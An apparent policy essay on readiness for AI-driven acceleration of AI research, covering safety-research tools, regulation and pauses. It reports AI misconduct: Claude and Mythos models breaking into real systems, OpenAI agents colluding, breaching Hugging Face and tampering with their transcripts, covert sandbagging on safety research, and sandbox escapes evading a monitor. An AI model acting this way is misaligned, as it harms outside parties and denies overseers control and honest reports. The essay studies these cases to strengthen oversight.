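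In 2024, Bowman's *The Checklist* described a "north-star" goal of roughly proving that a model has some property. Bowman expected even partial success to supply some of the most reliable evidence that a model is safe. One commenter gave interpretability less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. So far the commenter looks closer to the truth. Anthropic can now estimate how often a model acts on a suspicion, which is useful but far from proving that a model is safe.

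Developers could prepare for a change in model design by testing their tools on experimental models they don't intend to release. If a tool failed on one of these, they would know before relying on it for their next flagship model.

### Safety arguments that people can update

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in particular circumstances. Bowman wanted Anthropic to keep a few detailed drafts at all times, revise them as it learned more, and prioritize research that would strengthen them.

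Developers may have made more progress here than on any other task on the list. Anthropic laid out its August argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, with the main ways they could be wrong and a review by Claude. It also updates the argument for individual models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on April 7, and the company corrected it three days later, partly to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that by November the company was presenting the update for a new model as a "delta", meaning the changes from an earlier assessment.

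Writing up only the changes saves time but is risky if nobody rereads the rest. One August claim, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, rests partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. That experience is reasonable evidence about a closely related model but much weaker evidence about a redesigned one.

A safety argument would be ready for an acceleration if each claim came with a list of changes that would undermine it. If a model began to reason without writing its reasoning down, for example, staff could immediately identify the claims that depend on reading that reasoning and revise them, without revisiting the claims about physical security. Someone outside the company would also have to check the revised argument before staff began to depend on the model.

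Bowman suggested a test for Anthropic's safety policy that would also suit these arguments. If another developer adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thought the dangers were mostly nonsense, a well-written policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make its failures easy to see. Anthropic's August claims might not pass, because a sceptical manager could interpret "somewhat unlikely" in almost any way.

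### Models with planted faults

Researchers test a detection method on a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately given a fault. Without this test, when the method finds nothing wrong with another model, it is hard to tell whether that model is sound or the method doesn't work.

Suppose a method catches 80% of faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If one model in 20 is faulty, only about 46% of the models it flags will be faulty, so the company should investigate a flagged model before scrapping it. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1%. To calculate either number, researchers must first test the method on models whose faults are known.

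Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is an urgent problem. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten ways of detecting it. AISI also tests whether models sabotage safety research when they act as research assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage in four models, though two of them often refused the tasks and could tell a test from real use.

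GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research makes the problem more pressing. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that many people had thought even checking for this was silly and paranoid. Detection methods tested only on general underperformance might miss this narrower kind, so researchers need model organisms that hold back only on safety research.

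This research would be ready if developers kept a varied collection of models with planted faults (model organisms), rebuilt it for each generation, and mixed in sound models so that testers didn't know which was which. The collection should include faults that appear only after months of use, and researchers have to start on those early. Even with such a collection, detection rates on model organisms are probably too optimistic, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself in training.

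### Secure places to do the research

Safety researchers sometimes have to provoke the behaviour they fear, which is dangerous if the model can reach the outside world. In the July incident, AISI gave the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations.

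AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs them. Several teams worked on this with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Even so, AISI could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, about eight weeks after it reported the incident, and it has more work to do.

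In other cases the evaluators didn't know about the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models broke into real systems after being told they had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that staff found only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A search on that scale would be impossible without AI, but it finds incidents only after the damage has been done.

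Models are also getting better at escaping sandboxes unnoticed. AISI tested Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, against a monitor that had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, which is a good reason to build sandboxes that can only be escaped through such steps.

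A secure environment would be ready if someone independent checked before each test that it had no unintended connections, and if staff could watch the test live and stop it. It would also have to protect the models from theft. Bowman left for a later stage the strictest security, meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. The same commenter thought companies would need that security once AI made their software researchers more than five times as productive. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift is about right, Anthropic has already passed that point.

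Bowman's most mistaken forecast also concerns access. *The Checklist* predicted that companies would probably not trust models with broad access to their infrastructure and code, so engineers' time would remain a constraint. Within two years, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The commenter had predicted that companies would find such limits unacceptable and advised preparing for that. Secure environments now have to contain agents that help build and maintain the company's own systems, as well as models being tested. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

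### Will the methods still work after a redesign?

Early work could be wasted if AI systems redesign their successors. A tool that reads one kind of network may be useless on another, and OpenAI's results show that design changes can weaken a method that its safety cases partly rely on. Anthropic also says its August argument is limited by the possibility that models will change suddenly with scale.

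This is a serious problem for interpretability tools and for any safety argument that relies on earlier models. It also affects model organisms, because researchers have to build new ones for each design. It matters less for tests of behaviour, which don't depend on how a model works inside, although a more capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Keeping a system physically disconnected from the network works for any design, and records of how well people review code don't depend on the model.

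Even if a tool fails on a new model, researchers can reuse some of the work that went into it. Suppose a team takes 12 months to develop a tool and spends nine of them on skills, software and planted-fault tests that it can reuse. Redesigning the tool then takes three months. If the old tool no longer finds planted faults in the new model, the developer also knows not to trust it. Being able to check other methods this way may be the best reason to build model organisms (models with planted faults) early.

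A developer could also treat ease of inspection as a requirement and reject a slightly better design that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's research helps by identifying which design choices make monitoring harder, but competition will tempt developers to ignore the findings.

### Would it be cheaper to wait?

Chen and colleagues' agents have already devised safety methods far more cheaply than human researchers could. If prices keep falling, a dollar may buy far more research next year than it does today.

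Suppose a task takes a team 20 months, and in a year AI will make the work ten times as fast. A team that waits for the AI finishes after 14 months. A team that starts now and uses the AI when it arrives finishes after about 13, so waiting delays the result by about five weeks and saves a year of work. But if six of the 20 months are a trial that nobody can shorten, the team that waits needs more than 19 months, while the team that runs the trial first still finishes in about 13.

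The case for waiting until the acceleration is therefore strong for better fixes to known faults and for much of the work on aligning far superhuman systems. It is reasonable for programming interpretability tools and drafting safety arguments, but weak for building secure environments and running slow trials. There is no case for waiting to collect records of unaided human work.

Waiting also depends on people being able to trust the AI that does the work. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that if the models were misaligned, people would at best be unable to use their most capable tools, and at worst would "foolishly trust them" and miss the sabotage. They thought researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether they did.

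The commenter on Bowman's list proposed a more careful form of delegation. Developers would build AI about as capable as the best human experts, establish that it was trustworthy, and then defer to it even on questions where people couldn't check its answers. They would try to gain more than three years before having to build anything much more capable. AI would do most of the research under this plan, but the early tests would matter even more because people would have little chance to correct a mistaken decision to trust it.

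MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early work can make AI useful sooner, for example by collecting good data and defining questions clearly. This applies well to safety research, since Chen's agents relied on tests that people had already built. If a researcher builds a reliable test for covert sandbagging this year, next year's models may be able to do most of the work of fixing the sandbagging.

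## The institutions needed before the acceleration

Safety research gives people better ways to examine an AI system, but somebody also needs the right to examine it and the power to act on what they find. Outsiders currently see inside AI companies mostly by invitation. Governments can change this, but they have to pass a law, hire people who understand AI research, get them security clearances, and earn enough trust that engineers will tell them what is going wrong. Each of these steps can take months or years, while the events governments would have to handle could take weeks.

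Illinois moved quickly by the standards of legislatures. A senator introduced the state's first *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) on February 3, and the governor signed another bill of the same name, SB 315, on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its most demanding provision, an annual outside audit, starts a year later. If software efficiency doubles every six months, it will double nearly four times between the first bill's introduction and the start of the audits.

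Governments can't simply extend the oversight they use for nuclear power, aviation and finance to self-improving AI. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) point out in *How to govern self-improving AI* that this oversight assumes that people can understand the work and keep up with it, and that someone is accountable for it. They think self-improving AI undermines all three assumptions.

### From a warning sign to a decision

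Suppose that in early 2027 staff at an American AI company notice that its algorithms are improving three times as fast as they did the previous autumn, and nobody can explain half of the gain. No one has been hurt and no system has escaped. The table traces the path from this discovery to a federal decision on whether to require extra safeguards before the next training run.

| Step | Present arrangements | Prepared arrangements |
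|---|---|---|
| The company confirms the measurement | 14 days | 4 days, with an auditor watching |
| The news reaches a state regulator | 45 days, in the next quarterly summary | 1 day, under a duty to report the figure |
| The regulator reads it and asks questions | 21 days | 1 day |
| The regulator tells federal officials | 14 days | 1 day, by an agreed route |
| Officials find experts and get them clearance and access | 60 days | 1 day, from a standing list |
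| The experts investigate | 77 days | 7 days, starting from the auditor's records |
| Officials decide | 30 days | 2 days, under a rehearsed plan |
| Total | 261 days | 17 days |

Only two figures in the middle column have a firm basis. State laws call for summaries every three months, so the average wait is about 45 days, and METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The rest are guesses, and they may be optimistic. The summaries might not mention the acceleration, because they cover only assessments the company has made of catastrophic risk. If officials found that they had no power to act, passing a new law as fast as Illinois passed its own would add five months.

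Of the 244 days saved, 173 come from spending less time waiting for the summary, finding experts and investigating. Institutions can save most of that time without anyone thinking faster, but only if they have already written the reporting rule, cleared the experts and recorded what normal progress looks like.

The difference matters even if progress soon slows. In the earlier scenario, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and each later one takes longer. The software would be little more than halfway through the first doubling after 17 days, but more than 16 times as efficient after 261 days.

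### Auditors inside the company

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan and colleagues proposed ways to prepare governments for that possibility. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026), so the proposals don't commit their employers. They are options for policymakers to consider rather than draft laws. Some would limit the pace of AI progress, while others would help governments see what is happening and prepare for it.

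One option is to place independent auditors permanently inside certain companies. They could be government officials or accredited private auditors. Chan and colleagues compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

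Chan and colleagues leave open whether these people would only audit a company's research or also supervise it. In the example above, an auditor could have shortened the delay, but only a supervisor with legal powers could have held up the training run. Either would need a legal right, which METR did not have at Anthropic, to see unredacted records and report without the company's permission.

Illinois will soon have something closer to this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, entitles an auditor to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job and bars financial interests between auditor and company. But the auditor checks once a year whether the company has complied with the law and with its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

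Ginns and colleagues would give the company less control. An AI monitor from a different developer would check the riskier actions of the AI doing the research and report to an outside review panel. The panel would answer to a government body and could bypass the company's board. If a monitor froze the work, only a person on the panel could restart it. In Ginns and colleagues' own thought experiment, the design stopped three of five imagined incidents before they took effect.

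Staffing could be the hardest part. Placing six auditors at each of five companies would take 30 people, twelve times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. They would need to understand frontier research well enough to get a job at the companies they inspect, yet be willing to stay on as auditors.

### The same figures from every company

An embedded auditor gets to know one company well, but a regulator can compare several only if they all report the same figures. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, which would help economists estimate the returns to research (r). Companies would also report several of the measurements discussed earlier, such as AI's share of the research and its role in high-stakes decisions, and explain how they decide to use AI more widely in their own work.

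A legislature would have to create this duty, and a regulator could define the indicators. New York has made a start with a law that gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether that authority covers a detailed list of indicators. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of these figures voluntarily, in forms that are hard to compare.

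Toner and colleagues found that experts' views on whether an intelligence explosion is coming rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting it. A regulator could use the data for decisions that make sense on either view, such as where to send more auditors.

Officials also need enough staff to review the incident reports they receive. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, says OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Reviewing 20,000 reports at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working full time for a year. A regulator that demanded every report before hiring those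 people would collect many reports it couldn't review.

### Emergency plans

Chan and colleagues want governments to keep plans ready for crises such as loss of control over AI, geopolitical instability and sudden job losses. They also suggest that governments agree on incident procedures with AI companies and the operators of their data centres. This work is mainly for national governments, which have emergency powers and security services.

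A plan for an AI incident does not give anyone new powers. It should name the official who decides, the existing law that allows the decision, and a contact at the data centre who can be reached at any hour. If officials find that no such law exists, they can ask the legislature to pass one while there is still time.

Some rehearsal has begun. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs exercises in which participants face an imaginary AI crisis, with someone playing the president's National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one series of these. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but they won't show whether a real company would respond when contacted.

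Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI in policymaking so that they can respond faster. That could shorten several steps in the table, such as reading a long technical report. But in a crisis at an AI company, the best model for advising the government might be that company's own. To avoid depending on it, officials could arrange access to a competitor's model in advance, or keep an older model they have already tested.

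### Ways to contest misuse

AI can also escape proper oversight while doing what its owner wants. A government agency with exclusive access to a far better model could search records, draft legal arguments and plan faster than the courts and legislature supposed to restrain the agency. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while no one can vastly outperform everyone else.

One proposal would give citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful or harmful uses. Governments could also publish key information about the AI systems they use, require AI to follow the law, and buy AI tools that help their branches check one another. Legislatures are best placed to start, because they can fund tools for their own investigators and for the courts. Civil society groups have no power to compel answers, so they would depend more on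 published information and lawsuits.

Existing law offers them little help. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report dangers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets members of the public report an incident, but it gives them no right to sue over a violation and exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests. New York and Illinois also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. That limit is understandable in a state law, but it leaves one of the most worrying possibilities in the September paper to Congress and the federal courts.

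### What the law reaches inside a company

A company can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger the public report required for a release. The laws impose weaker duties on internal use.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
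|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Internal use | Risk summaries every three months | Risk summaries every three months | Risk summaries every three months | Probably covered, but untested |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Required throughout a model's life |
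| Outside checks | No regular audit | No regular audit | Annual audit | Regulators can request documents |

The state laws are similar because Illinois and New York used much of California's template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. The 15-day limit is shorter when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

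Kwon and Casper find that regulators cannot independently verify these summaries because they don't receive the underlying test data. Companies must also review the risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither California nor New York defines the word. A company largely decides for itself when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a model in January and adjusts it every day in February. By March the model may be substantially different, although no single change seemed worth reporting.

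The EU's rules may reach further, depending on how courts read them. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", but exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act could cover internal use, though research and testing before that use arguably fall outside it. Even if the Act applies, companies must give regulators their most detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

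New York's definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete hacking tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Most of New York's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue either way on whether its agents' behaviour met this definition.

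A rapid acceleration with no accident would not count as an incident, so the 72-hour limit would never start for the company in the example, whose algorithms suddenly improved three times as fast.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers.

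### A channel between the US and China

Other countries may need to know about an incident too. If an American AI system broke into computers in China, officials there would want to know whether it was an accident or an attack. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and agree on norms for reporting early warning signs. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

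Such a channel needs people at both ends who can recognise a serious incident and are allowed to talk about it. New York's law sends ordinary incident reports to a state office, which may pass them to other government bodies but doesn't have to, so the American official in charge of the channel could learn about an American company's accident from China before hearing about it from anyone in the United States.

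Each government will also hesitate to admit an accident that reveals how capable its country's systems are, and may suspect the other of lying. Reporting minor incidents first would help officials learn what an honest report looks like before they receive an alarming one.

### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, as Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the US invest now in being able to choose a policy later, because it doesn't yet know which policy it will want.

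RAND identifies five main uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress dangerous projects. It describes seven strategies the US might adopt, depending on the answers. These include developing superintelligence jointly with China, seeking a verified global halt, leaving safety to markets and competition, and, bleakest of all, building hardened settlements so that some people survive.

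Some preparations would be useful under most of these strategies. Officials who can tell how much computing power a foreign project uses could help enforce an agreement or judge a rival's progress. RAND also recommends regulatory expertise, tools for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly aims to preserve decision-makers' long-term options. It proposes concentrating on avoiding disaster and making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

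This is good advice about what to build, but it leaves open when to choose. AI development continues while a government prepares, and some options may be lost. A global halt, for example, would be harder to enforce once more projects could build dangerous systems. Clark, whose own company is among those developing advanced AI, thinks the US is mostly following the acceleration strategy, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

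### Capture, secrecy and rules made too early

New institutions could end up serving the companies they oversee. Regulators need experts, most of whom work for AI companies or might want to. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, although they can't make the payment depend on the result. New York will charge developers for the cost of running its oversight office, which is safer because the office still chooses its own staff. A regulator could reduce the risk further by assigning auditors itself and moving them between companies.

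Governments can misuse these institutions too. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, but a company with an urgent case might still have to wait for a court.

Secrecy is a more difficult problem, because some of it is justified. Detailed reports on how a company speeds up its research could help competitors and foreign spies, and a regulator that collects them from every company becomes an attractive target. Illinois lets companies require auditors to read sensitive material on site without copying it. Companies may also redact what they publish, but must generally describe the kind of information they removed and why. These are reasonable compromises, but the public will still have trouble judging whether the regulators are doing their job. New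 York's first public report on incidents isn't due until 2028, and Illinois's until 2029, and both will combine and anonymise the cases.

Rules may also go out of date. The New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If training efficiency doubles every six months, then after two years a company could train an equally capable model with about 6 × 10^24 operations, and the laws would not cover it. A well-funded company that kept its best models for its own research might also fall below the laws' revenue threshold for large developers, even though its work could be what regulators most needed to see.

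Experts may still disagree when the acceleration begins, so rather than wait for better knowledge, legislatures could set oversight powers early and leave the details adjustable. The law would establish who can demand information, how fast a company must answer and who can enter its buildings, while a regulator would revise the list of indicators and the technical thresholds. This discretion would give companies more to lobby for, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons for each change.

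## Slowing development so that oversight can catch up

When research outpaces the people who check it, a company or government can speed up the checking or slow down the research. Slowing down provides the calendar time needed for long trials, outside reviews and other work that must be done in sequence. But a company that stopped training for three months and did nothing else would resume with the same tests, reviewers and unanswered questions.

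| Form of slowdown | What decides how much time it buys | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops or slows alone | The size of its lead and its rivals' pace | Its own decision |
| Speed limit on capability growth | How strict the limit is | A way to measure progress, and probably a law |
| Pause triggered by a threshold | How soon the developer can meet the conditions for resuming | A trigger, those conditions, and someone to judge both |
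| International halt | How long countries comply | An agreement and a way to check compliance |

### Spending a lead

Suppose one company is three months ahead, meaning its nearest rival would need three months at its present pace to build an equally capable model. If the leader alone stops and the rival keeps that pace, the leader has about three months before the rival catches up. That falls to six weeks if the rival doubles its pace immediately, or to about eleven weeks if the rival's pace rises gradually, doubling over six months.

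A leader with a three-month lead gains no more delay by slowing down than by stopping. At half speed, it stays in front for six months but makes three months' worth of progress in that time, so it has delayed its progress by only three months.

Three months is enough for some useful work. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and AISI needed about eight weeks to make its test environment safe enough to resume most of its testing. Other work would not fit, such as developing a deception test that takes two years to build or observing how an agent behaves over six months.

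The leader also has to decide when to use its lead to slow down. If it waits, it will have better AI that can do more safety research per month. But if both companies are developing AI twice as fast by then, the same lead in capability will last six weeks instead of twelve, which halves the time for any work that AI can't speed up.

Anthropic acknowledges that one company could pause immediately, but thinks this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. A lone pause would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that Anthropic considers missing. If the companies that caught up were less careful, everyone could end up less safe. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if all companies slow down, but a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

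This is a good argument against relying on one company for a long pause, but it is much weaker against a short pause, since a company three months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be eleven weeks ahead.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

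The break-in was one of two reasons for slowing down. The other came on August 7, when OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had committed to pause at that level.

OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its research systems from the internet, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of what its models did. It restarted research tasks one by one as they met the new rules, moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. By August 18 the pause was over, but many tasks involving Astra were still waiting, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while OpenAI looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI released the model on September 3, going by the dates in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep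 scaling at maximum speed*.

Some of the changes slow research permanently. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. With a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the work by about a sixth. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is fast for a company, but the agents at DeepMind's simulated conference took only 27 minutes to cheat on every remaining problem.

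The two-week pause suited repairs that OpenAI could define in advance. Staff knew which connections to close and could test whether they had closed them. They were much less likely to find out in two weeks whether their training methods would keep later models honest.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't join in. It had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

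### The calls for caution in September

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), both of whom went further in September.

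Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The same essay explains why a complete stop might have drawbacks. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Safety methods have also tended to come from general progress. For example, developers could not read a model's chain of thought until they had built models that reason in words. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. We would expect a company that wants a rule to bind everyone to call for restraint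 while it keeps competing, though doing both invites an obvious charge of inconsistency.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate, adding that progress would still seem fast. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises the two developments that led to this call. AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei still thinks a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because studying alignment in the models of the time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

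A pause is therefore most useful once models are capable enough for researchers to learn about the dangers by studying the models, but before they are capable enough to cause the worst harms. This period may be short.

In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei also says that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. A three-month lead would provide between an eighth and a quarter of that time, so even on Amodei's fairly optimistic estimate, one company could not gain enough time on its own.

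### Speed limits

A speed limit lets development continue but stops it from getting too fast to follow. Chan and colleagues list a speed limit among their options for governments. In late November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, the fourth of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each of them.

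Anthropic is also trying a very mild limit on itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

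The arithmetic supports Häggström. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in about nine. Each wait then delays research by only about five days, or about a month over six generations.

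A fixed two-week wait would matter more if the cycle became very short, because it would take up less than a tenth of a six-month cycle but two thirds of a three-week one. It would also give staff time to examine a model before it affected the next one, provided they had tests they could finish in two weeks.

A stricter limit could delay progress by years. In the earlier model of the feedback loop, with r at 2 and a first doubling of six months, software efficiency doubles ten times in 1.7 years. If a law required every doubling to take at least six months, the same progress would take five years. With r at 1 or below, every doubling would take at least six months anyway, so the law would not slow progress.

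It would be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the method, and a company that had a quarter of fast progress would presumably argue for the lowest estimate. Regulators could instead limit the size of training runs, since computing power is easier to measure, but better algorithms would weaken that limit. In Cotra's example, algorithms improve three times as fast as before, which doubles the overall pace of progress. Freezing the size of training runs would only reduce that to one and a half times the original pace.

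### Anthropic's dropped commitment and the November statement

A commitment to pause under specified conditions can be stricter than a limit on the pace of development, and it doesn't slow development until those conditions are met. In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, so it can still choose to pause but no longer promises to do so regardless of what its competitors do.

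The argument for the change is that a company that expects to break a promise under pressure shouldn't keep it on paper, since outsiders may rely on it instead of passing a law. The argument against is that managers now have to decide whether to stop when stopping is most expensive. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI R&D. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on November 19 the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Announcing a pause between those dates would have taken unusual resolve.

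The day before the offering, a coalition led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cite the dropped pause commitment.

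More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants development to stop; Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants it to go faster; and Geoffrey Irving, who thinks the companies' approach to alignment could work. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but Soares and Verdon would not agree on a remedy, and the statement doesn't offer one. The accusation of racing applies equally to OpenAI and others, although the organisers say that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

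### What verification would have to detect

Anthropic has dropped its old promise and now says only that it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The word "expect" leaves Anthropic some room not to pause, but these conditions at least describe the arrangements that somebody would have to set up.

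Anthropic considers a slowdown harder to verify than an arms control agreement. A missile silo stays in one place, is visible to satellites and has only one purpose. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the images don't show whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or predicting the weather. Companies would also have a strong incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

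A developer can also cheat by spreading its work over a longer time. A training run that needs 100,000 chips for 100 days could instead use 10,000 chips for 1,000 days. If efficiency doubled every six months, after two years the original run would need only 6,250 chips for 100 days, which would be much easier to hide among machines doing ordinary business.

Inspectors would have to look for AI agents doing algorithm research as well as for large training runs. These agents are already trained, and from outside the building, running them looks much like serving a chatbot to customers. If a pause covered training but not this research, a company could end it with much better methods and quickly make up the lost time.

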